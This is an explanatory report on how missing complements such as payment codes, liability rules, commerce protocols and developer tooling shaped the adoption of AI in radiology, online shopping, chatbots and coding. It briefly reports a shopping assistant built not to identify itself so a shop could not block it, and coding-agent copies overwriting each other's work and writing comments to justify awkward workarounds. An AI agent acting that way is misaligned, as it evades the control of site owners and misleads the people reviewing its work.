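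The trial used one centre, one brand of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists. Its saving came from removing second readings, but in the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, considers it fairly easy to start because a region mainly has to connect the software to its computer systems.

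### Who gets paid when no doctor reads the scan

FDA approval is no longer the main obstacle for most medical AI. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by July 2025, but far fewer have their own route to payment. In 2026, Serif Health, a company that analyses medical prices, examined 21 groups of AI-related procedures with 48 billing codes in total.

A November 2026 market report by the data company MedScout concludes that payment determines which imaging tools hospitals use widely, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). It also finds that hospitals buy AI to handle more scans with the radiologists they have, rather than to replace them. Wide use may also lead to payment, since a tool that many hospitals already use is more likely to get a payment code.

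*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers in the United States, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It adds that it is unclear who would be responsible for a diagnosis that software missed. The diabetic eye test avoids both problems because it has its own payment code and its maker accepts liability. Its task is also narrow, since it only decides who should see a specialist.

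Doctors' pay could become another obstacle, because radiologists who lose income with every scan they hand over to AI have a reason to resist the change. Many breast radiologists are now paid according to how much work they do, measured in units assigned to each service. In October 2026 the radiologist Wendie Berg suggested that this system, combined with AI that reads scans on its own, could lead to "dramatic shifts in compensation", according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026).

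### Why there are more radiologists than in 2016

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might take ten years. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates the prediction about AI from the advice about training. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that radiologists would work with AI.

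Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was clearly wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and that their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job openings, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has risen by 55% since 2016, to 400. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. A radiology residency often takes five or six years, so hospitals that followed Hinton's advice would have been short of new radiologists from about 2022.

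Rising demand is the simplest explanation for this growth. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and more people had health insurance. AI may have added to the demand by making scans faster and cheaper. If the number of scans rose by 25% and the number of radiologists by 10%, each radiologist handled about 14% more. This is a rough estimate because the two figures cover different periods, but it fits radiologists' complaints of overwork. Demand alone does not explain why people still read all these scans, because hospitals could have met it with software.

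Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that when AI takes over some of the reading of scans, radiologists will spend more time advising other doctors, monitoring patients and carrying out procedures. He expects the job to survive until AI can do every part of it. The history of AT&T counts against this argument, since its telephone operators also did varied work and dial service still cut their numbers sharply. Having varied work probably slows the replacement of radiologists, but it protects them less if they spend most of the day reading scans.

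The lack of complementary payment and liability rules explains more directly why a person still reads each scan. A hospital that relied on software alone would lose Medicare's payment and might have to defend a missed diagnosis without a doctor who had seen the image. American payment rules cannot be the whole reason, since the Swedish researchers also had a radiologist read every mammogram. Even in Sweden, software might have removed most of the remaining work if it could have safely cleared most of the images on its own. If insurers and courts accepted readings by software alone, radiologists' workload could fall quickly, because many hospitals already have the software.

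## AI shopping agents: payments, access to websites and responsibility for a purchase

Online shops and card companies wrote their rules on the assumption that a person makes the final decision. AI agents can now find a product, fill in a shop's forms and pay, and several companies offer such agents to the public. But Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reports that agents placed only about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday.

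### One purchase, step by step

Suppose someone tells an agent to buy black running shoes in size 9 for at most $120, with delivery by Friday. The agent goes through the same steps as a human customer, and at nearly every step it uses systems that were designed for a person looking at the screen.

| Step | What existing systems assume | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the product | A person looks at pictures, reviews and adverts | The agent needs prices, sizes and descriptions that software can read |
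| Proving whom it acts for | The customer logs in, and the shop blocks automated visitors | The agent must show that it is not a thief's software and that a real customer sent it |
| Recording permission | Pressing the "buy" button shows consent to an item and a price | The user may have agreed only to general limits |
| Paying | The buyer types in a card number or opens a digital wallet | The agent needs a way to pay that it cannot use for anything else |
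| Fraud checks | The buyer types and moves a mouse like a person | The shop needs other evidence that the order is genuine |
| Tax and stock | The buyer sees the final total and current stock on the shop's page | An agent working from a copied product list may have neither |
| Delivery | The buyer checks the address and reads the shop's emails | The agent must supply the right address and pass on any problems |
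| Refund | The customer contacts the shop | The shop must know whether the agent may arrange a return |
| Dispute | The bank asks whether the cardholder authorised the payment | The bank must compare the order with the user's instructions |

Fraud checks are an obstacle for shopping agents because many depend on typing patterns, mouse movements and the time a visitor spends on each page. Activant Capital, which invests in fraud-prevention companies, notes that purchases by agents lack these signals and so look nearly identical to fraud.

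A simple calculation shows why a shop might turn away genuine agents. Let f be the share of automated orders that are fraudulent, m the profit on a genuine order and L the loss on a fraudulent one. If the shop accepts all automated orders, its average gain per order is

(1 − f)m − fL,

which is positive only if f is less than m/(m + L). With invented values of $20 for m and $100 for L, the shop should accept automated orders only if fewer than one in six is fraudulent. While genuine agents are rare, the share is probably much higher, and blocking all automated visitors makes sense. But if the shop can recognise genuine agents, it can accept their orders and keep blocking the rest.

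### Instant Checkout, September 2025 to March 2026

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe tried to supply many of the missing connections. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy one item at a time from selected merchants without leaving ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time, according to Digital Commerce 360. In October PayPal announced it would adopt the technical standard behind the service, which OpenAI and Stripe had published for anyone to use.

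OpenAI scaled the service back in early March 2026. Merchants could still build apps inside ChatGPT, but most of those apps sent customers to the merchant's own website to pay. The Information, which broke the story, reported that only a dozen merchants using Shopify had been live on the service. A month earlier, Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, had put the number closer to 30, according to *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, an analysis by the market research firm Forrester.

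Walmart also took part and gave the only published conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase. Forrester quotes Walmart's statement to Wired that the rate was "three times lower" for products sold inside the chat than for products that required clicking through to its website. This means the rate inside the chat was one third of the click-through rate of purchase. The comparison is not exact because the two groups of products were different, but the gap is large.

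Walmart then decided to put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT, with plans for a lasting shopping basket and loyalty rewards. Users in a pilot reportedly bought at about 70% of the rate of people using Walmart's website directly. Walmart had compared Instant Checkout with a different group, the people who clicked through from ChatGPT, so the two results do not show that Sparky doubled sales.

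### Why so few people bought inside the chat

Some of the problems were practical. ChatGPT got most of its product information from shops' web pages or lists supplied by merchants, and these often did not show which products a merchant had set aside to sell through ChatGPT. Forrester found that AI assistants displayed products that were out of stock or that merchants had never meant to sell through them. Payments also involve heavy legal compliance. Chris Jones, a payments consultant quoted in American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments*, adds the difficulty of handling identity, fraud, tax, liability and loyalty schemes across thousands of merchants.

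Demand was weak too. In a December 2025 Forrester survey, 35% of American Gen Z adults online had used ChatGPT to search for products in the past month, as had 32% of Millennials and 23% of Gen X. But when Forrester asked regular users of AI assistants in the United States, Britain and Canada in March 2026 how they used them, buying something inside the assistant was the least common use. Forrester also describes use of Instant Checkout as low and stagnant from start to finish, though it gives no percentage.

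Low use is poor evidence of low demand when hardly any shops are available. Walmart's result is more informative, because its customers could buy inside the chat and mostly did not. But they may have disliked the checkout, which handled one item at a time, rather than the idea of buying through an assistant.

Merchants also had reasons to keep customers on their own sites. OpenAI let them accept orders, deliver goods and keep the customer relationship, but a shopper who stays in ChatGPT does not see the shop's other offers. Forrester advised its clients to keep the checkout and the data and profit margin that come with it. Gap's chief technology officer preferred Google's rival standard because it gave merchants more control.

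Low use and the shortage of merchants probably reinforced each other, as with scanners and barcodes. But Walmart's experience suggests signing up more merchants would not have been enough without a better way to buy.

Alibaba had less of a coordination problem in China because it owns or has backed the main services involved. In January 2026 it connected its AI app, Qwen, to its own shopping service and to the payment system Alipay. Within a month, Alipay had passed 120 million AI payments, mostly through Qwen and mainly for food and drinks. This total does not show how many purchases an agent made on its own, and people may be more willing to order a drink than a coat through a chat. Still, it is strong evidence that use can grow quickly when one group of companies controls the app, the shop and the payment system.

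### How the payment standards differ

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the standard behind Instant Checkout, remained after the service ended. It connects an AI assistant to a shop's own checkout. The assistant sends the shop the user's chosen item and delivery address, and the shop returns a total including tax and delivery. Once the user approves, the assistant sends a payment token in place of the card number. Only that shop can use the token, and only up to a set amount. The shop charges the token and handles delivery and refunds.

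| Standard | Main backers | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | A connection to the shop's catalogue and checkout |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, Shopify, Walmart, Target, Etsy and Wayfair | A similar connection, with shopping baskets and links to loyalty accounts |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | A signed record of what the user authorised |
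| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Proof of which agent is visiting a shop |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Card tokens made for AI agents |

Google launched UCP in January 2026 and added the basket and loyalty features in March. ACP and UCP compete because both link an assistant to a checkout. The other three deal mostly with trust, and a shop can use them alongside either one.

With AP2, the user signs digital instructions with a cryptographic key. One instruction can set limits in advance, such as black shoes for no more than $120, while another can approve a particular basket at a particular price. Changing an instruction later invalidates its signature, so a bank can check what the user agreed to. But the bank cannot tell from the signature whether the user was wise to agree, or whether "running shoes" meant track shoes or trail shoes.

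With Visa's system, an agent signs its requests to a shop so the shop can tell the agent apart from an unknown program. Mastercard's tokens let a bank see that an agent is making the payment. Both companies were still testing on a small scale when OpenAI pulled back. Visa had reported "hundreds" of completed purchases in December 2025, and in March 2026 Mastercard said a test with the Spanish bank Santander "does not constitute a commercial rollout at this stage".

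Merchants now face rival standards, a problem grocery manufacturers also feared before the barcode. Payment companies ease the problem by connecting merchants to several standards at once. Stripe, which helped design ACP, has also agreed to support UCP. Such companies can help small shops in roughly the way shared cash machine networks helped small banks, though each shop still has to keep its product data accurate.

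### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop may not want agents at all. Amazon told the AI company Perplexity so before Perplexity released its web browser, Comet, in 2025. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. It takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Perplexity chose not to include a label in the browser's requests that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon tried other technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and sued in November 2025.

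Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. On March 9, 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued, though she had called the decision close. She thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. The order was on hold during the appeal.

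A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled it on August 4. Judge Milan Smith reasoned in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers, because only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the user's computer. The law applies to a person who gains access, and the panel regarded the assistant as a tool, so that person was the user.

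Amazon objected that the assistant chose its own steps under the direction of Perplexity's servers, unlike an ordinary browser that fills in an address. This is the best argument against the ruling, because the user may never see most of the pages the assistant visits. Amazon also cited a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, which had used people's accounts to send messages through Facebook. Smith replied that the court in that case had assumed access without examining it.

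The panel also considered that Amazon's interpretation of the hacking law might have made ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. Because the law is mainly criminal, courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since its claim that the assistant might pick a worse price or product was fairly abstract.

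Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The ruling concerns one browser, on the evidence so far, and is not a final judgment. It does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under contract or other law for what the assistant does. A company with more control over its agent might get a different result. An agent whose maker's servers contact a shop directly might look the same as Comet to a shopper, but Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that it would carry more risk.

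Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. The panel had expressly left this option open by noting that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

LinkedIn won a similar case by relying on its user agreement. The Ninth Circuit had found that the data company hiQ was probably not hacking when it collected public LinkedIn profiles. But according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a lower court later found that hiQ had broken the user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages against hiQ and a permanent ban.

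### Do agents need special connections?

An agent that can use a shop's ordinary web pages does not have to wait for the shop to adopt a standard. When OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout, the payments consultant Aaron McPherson argued in American Banker that AI companies would no longer need to build their own connections, because agents would soon be able to use websites designed for people.

Within months, purchase data supported McPherson. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on orders at merchants that use the company's fraud prevention, reports that the share of agents' purchases made through shops' ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7 to 80% in the week of November 23. Muse, a free personal agent that Meta released in September, uses ordinary pages and placed 53% of agents' orders in late November, compared with 19% for xAI's Grok and 18% for ChatGPT, which still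 used ACP.

Agents placed about 16 times as many orders at the end of November as in early September. Given the change in each method's share of orders, a rough estimate is that orders through ordinary pages rose about 85-fold (16 × 0.80 ÷ 0.15), while orders through special connections rose about fourfold (16 × 0.20 ÷ 0.85).

The growth suggests that the shortage of connected merchants had been an obstacle, but other factors may also have contributed to the growth. Muse was free and came from a company with a huge number of users, and AI models had improved since March.

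A shop's ordinary web pages provide current stock, the correct tax and the usual delivery options, so using them removes several of Instant Checkout's practical problems. But this does not show the shop who sent the agent or what the user authorised, and it works only while the shop allows the agent access.

On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's shopping agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and bypassed Amazon's personal recommendations. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords and payment details without seeing them. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

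Amazon has a legitimate security concern, but it also has a commercial interest in controlling what shoppers see. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. Amazon has its own agent, Buy For Me, which buys from other companies' websites. Merchants objected when Amazon began testing it in 2025.

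Better software made a technical connection less necessary for most shops. At Amazon, the largest American online shop, the missing complement was permission, which an agent cannot gain by getting better at using web pages. Signed identification could help a shop that wants to admit some agents, but it would also make unwanted agents easier to block, which gave Perplexity a reason not to label its assistant.

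### Who pays for a mistaken purchase?

Suppose the agent buys shoes for $115 that the shop will not take back, and the user dislikes them. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, and the agent stayed within its limits. A cardholder can usually dispute a charge if the goods never arrive or do not match their description, or if someone else used the card without permission. None of these grounds clearly covers a poor choice by the buyer's own software.

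The 1978 American law on debit payments, which limits customers' losses from stolen cash cards, does not treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave another person the card or code, unless the customer has told the bank that the person may no longer use it. Congress was thinking of a relative or friend, and it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person. If courts called the agent a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did for a different law, the order might count as the customer's own. Either way, the customer could have to pay for the agent's ordinary mistakes.

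A purchase made through a hacked agent is different, because the customer never gave the thief permission. However, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) links to a TechCrunch report from November that more banks were telling customers who use agents that they should not expect help, even if they were hacked. Such a policy gives cautious people a good reason to let an agent search but not pay.

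A signed record of permission would help most when an agent exceeds its instructions. If the user set a limit of $120 and the agent spent $300, the bank could see the difference. Someone would still have to decide whether the shop, the agent's maker or the bank should bear the loss. Unlike Britain's law on driverless cars, the payment standards do not by themselves name a responsible company in advance.

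### How much agents bought by late 2026

Estimates of AI shopping differ widely because companies count different things. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) gives a forecast of $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for the week around Black Friday. Stripe recorded $20 million of orders placed by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report that Landymore cites. Forter explains that figures for AI-influenced sales include any purchase in which AI played a part, even if a person chose the product and paid.

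Stripe had processed $40 billion of payments over the same days in 2025, so agents' orders came to about 0.05% of that amount, or one dollar in 2,000. In Forter's data, agents spent an average of $218 per order, compared with $98 for people buying directly. If that ratio held generally, Manic's figure of one order in 6,150 would be about one dollar in 2,800, a similarly small share. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) also puts agents below 1% of transactions and describes shoppers as cautious about delegating purchases.

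People were much more willing to use AI to choose products. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American retail sites from AI services rose 91% in a year. These visitors were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% in 2025. The figures show that many people will take a recommendation from AI and then complete the purchase themselves. They do not show that AI persuaded these visitors to buy, because they may have been closer to buying anyway.

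Purchases by AI agents were growing very quickly from a very small base. Agents' spending through Stripe reached 115 times its September 1 level, an annual rate of more than $1 billion, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). Their spending on Black Friday was 95% higher than on the previous Friday, though all shopping rises that day. Earlier in November, flights, hotels and other travel had made up more than 40% of agents' spending, perhaps because people find comparing trips tedious and would rather delegate it.

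In Landymore's account, one marketing director said shopping was "not really a problem to be solved", while Stripe's head of economic research called shopping agents "three-month-old technology" and said customers were coming back. Over the Black Friday weekend, 41% of those who bought through agents were doing so for the first time, so it is too early to know how many will make it a habit.

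## Chatbots and coding agents: when the missing piece arrives and use jumps

A shopping agent can do little at a shop that blocks it, but a chatbot needs only a person with a web browser. Billions of people already had one when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and about a million signed up within five days. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports more than 800 million weekly users by January 2026 and calls ChatGPT the fastest-adopted technology in history. ChatGPT spread so fast mainly because nobody had to wire a house or rebuild a factory to use it, so the comparison is a little unfair to older technologies.

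### What GPT-3 could do before ChatGPT

When ChatGPT launched, much of the ability behind it was already two and a half years old. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model, meaning software that learns from a huge amount of writing to predict how a text continues. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions, but users had to arrange their text so that the right answer was the most likely continuation. Someone who just typed a question might get more questions back, because questions often come in lists.

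Experienced users put a few solved examples before their question, a trick called few-shot prompting. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) did better with examples than the full 175-billion-parameter version did without them. The full version had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). Anyone who asked GPT-3 a question without examples was therefore missing a lot of what it could do. Few people could learn such tricks anyway, because developers had to apply for access until November 2021.

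In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions. People wrote roughly 13,000 example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People then compared several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. It used the second model's scores to adjust the first. The extra training took about 0.3% of the computing used for the original training.

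Human judges much preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI would have needed more than 3,900 times as much computing to please the judges equally by training a larger GPT-3. They consider this figure too optimistic, because the extra training aimed directly at the judges' preferences. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on many standard language tests, so the training seems mostly to have made existing abilities easier to use.

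### Was it the model or the chat page?

Developers could use OpenAI's instruction-trained models for ten months before ChatGPT launched, but no mass audience appeared. ChatGPT used a newer model from the same family, further trained for conversation, and put it on a free page where anyone could type a question and then a follow-up. The timing suggests that the page and the price made more difference in late 2022 than the improvements to the model.

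A fair test of whether a free chat page alone was enough would pair one with a weaker model. Meta came close to running this test in August 2022, when it put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on a model about the size of GPT-3, on the web for Americans. It never drew an audience comparable to ChatGPT's. This suggests that a free page was not enough, but the evidence is weak because Meta offered the chatbot in only one country.

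Dividing the credit into shares is hard for the same reason as with electric motors and factory layouts. Suppose the numbers of users, in millions, had been as follows (all four are invented).

| | Paid access for developers | Free chat page |
|---|---|---|
| Model that only continues text | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model trained to follow instructions | 0.5 | 100 |

Adding the page to the trained model brings in 99.5 million users, while adding the training when the page already exists brings in 99 million. Measured this way, each accounts for nearly all the growth, and their shares add up to almost 200%. It makes more sense to say that both were necessary and that the page came last.

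OpenAI could supply both pieces itself, without waiting for a law, a payment network or another company's standard, so the wait from GPT-3 to ChatGPT was only thirty months. The launch doesn't account for all the later growth to 800 million users, though, because OpenAI kept adding better models and features such as web search.

### Why programmers already had the complements

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. When coding agents arrived, most of what they needed was already in place, because programmers had spent decades building tools to work safely with each other.

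Code is text, which language models can read and write. Many projects also have automatic tests, small programs that check whether the software still does what it should, and these can find many mistakes in minutes without anyone reading the code. Version control records every change, so a programmer can see what an agent did and undo it. A bad change usually does little harm if someone catches it before release, whereas a self-driving car's mistake, such as driving into a construction zone, takes effect immediately. A programmer can also start using an agent without waiting for colleagues to change how they work.

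A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. The software around it, often called a scaffold or harness, lets it open files, run commands and receive the results. An agent asked to fix a bug can search the code, change it, run the tests, and use the error messages to keep revising until the tests pass.

A short calculation shows how much the tests contribute. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

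1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is about 83%. But the agent benefits only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Without tests, it would have to choose blindly, and its chance would stay at 30%. The actual gain is smaller because real attempts often repeat the same mistake and tests miss some faults.

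Davidson and colleagues tried to put such gains on a common scale. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is how many times as much training compute a model would need to perform as well without it. They worked from other researchers' published results, so most of their estimates are lower limits for a particular test.

| Technique | Gain, as a multiple of training computing | Computing needed for each answer |
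|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About the same |
| Prompting a model to work step by step | More than 9 | About 10 times as much |
| Generating 100 answers to a maths problem and having a trained checker pick one | More than 26 | About 200 times as much |
| Having an agent test and revise its own code | More than 10 | About 80 times as much |

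For example, the coding agent in the last row used GPT-3.5 and beat GPT-4 when GPT-4 was used without a scaffold, even though GPT-4 is more advanced and probably took about ten times as much compute to train.

These estimates are out of date, because AI companies have since trained models to reason step by step and use tools, so part of what the scaffold added in 2023 is now in the model. Davidson and colleagues had already found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in newer models. Researchers also tend to publish tests on which their technique works well. For some tasks the scale has no meaning, because a model without tools cannot run an experiment or edit a file, however much computing went into it.

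More recent measurements usually test the model and its tools together. One common measure is how long a person would need for the software tasks that a system completes about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about four minutes for the company's best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Programmers had tests and version control throughout, so the missing piece was an agent reliable enough to use them.

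Use rose quickly once such agents existed. GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the average rate in 2025. Agents tend to save in many small steps, so the amount of useful software probably rose much less. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

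### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun shows what an agent can do when the complements are unusually good. Bun is a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs. It had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, and Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, a language that automatically prevents many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. The port took eleven days with Claude in May 2026, and Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

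Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the new version and two others looked for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Up to 64 copies worked at once. Early on they kept overwriting each other's work, so he banned the commands responsible. When they began leaving long comments justifying awkward workarounds, he told the reviewing copies to reject them.

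None of the code worked when Claude finished the first draft. The tests then guided the repairs. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, are written in a third language, so they could be run on both versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed. The team later found and fixed 19 things that the port had broken and the tests had missed.

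The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product. But the result is easy to check. Claude Code switched to the new version in June, and the programmer Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy.

A port is close to the ideal job for an agent because the old program defines exactly what the new one should do. Most software projects have fewer tests and less certain goals. Sumner also says his team would never have spent a year on the port by hand. The agent therefore gave them a more stable program that they would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving them three years of engineers' time. The program may be worth more or less than that time.

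### METR's trials of experienced developers

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known experiment on whether AI makes programmers faster. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers mostly used models from early 2025, before coding agents were common.

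Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points. This was a good experiment, but it tested early tools on people who knew their code unusually well and so had less to gain from help.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

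METR considers the new results unreliable, mostly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR did not allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

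The missing tasks could change the answer a lot. A later analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, puts the average saving across the trial at about 6%. Suppose developers held back one task in five, and AI would have halved the time for each of those. If all tasks were equally long, the true saving would be

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 15%.

The analysis's own estimate is about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour AI. METR thinks that developers were probably getting more help from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data provide little evidence of how much more.

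METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks that are now quick but were never important, such as making an interactive chart of data they already understood. Even the lower figures may be too high, since METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group.

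### AI companies use their models first

Companies that make AI models employ many programmers, and their research consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers. They can therefore use a new model in that research without a permit, a payment system or anyone else's agreement.

Anthropic has published the most about this. The table combines its own article with figures from its stock market filing and its August risk report. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports the filing figures, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the risk report.

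| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| Code written by Claude | September 2026 | More than 90% |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April–June 2026 | 8 times |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | July–September 2026 | More than 45 times |
| Researchers' median estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | March 2026 | About 4 times |
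| Speed of AI research, compared with having no AI | August 2026 | Significantly faster, but less than twice as fast |

Before Anthropic released Claude Code to outside testers in February 2025, Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits. It took about 15 months to pass 80%. The increase from 8 to 45 times as much code within one quarter is so large that the two figures may not be counts of quite the same thing. Anthropic also warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the true productivity gain is almost certainly smaller.

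Still, there is no contradiction between 45 times as much code and research that is less than twice as fast. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Amdahl's law says that speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole only as far as the other parts allow. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code is half of the work in research. If coding becomes 8 times faster, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. If coding becomes 45 times faster, research goes only about 1.96 times as fast. The overall speedup can never exceed 2, because people still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and decide what the results mean.

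Reviewing code became one of the new bottlenecks. Anthropic's engineers could not read code as fast as Claude wrote it, so the company now has another copy of Claude check each proposed change first. Anthropic estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the faults behind past incidents on its website. Unlike AT&T's switches, a coding agent can do some of the extra work it creates. Other companies seem to be struggling more. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that only 70.8% of attempts to assemble and test new code now succeed, the lowest rate in five years.

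Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude runs. Its method, described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), started with about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous.

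An AI model may not judge its own importance reliably, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to report a high number. A scale with steps can also make change look more sudden than it is, since a small improvement may move many similar tasks from one level to the next at once. But the figures on code show change in the same direction.

Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Those time estimates came from AI models, so they are rough.

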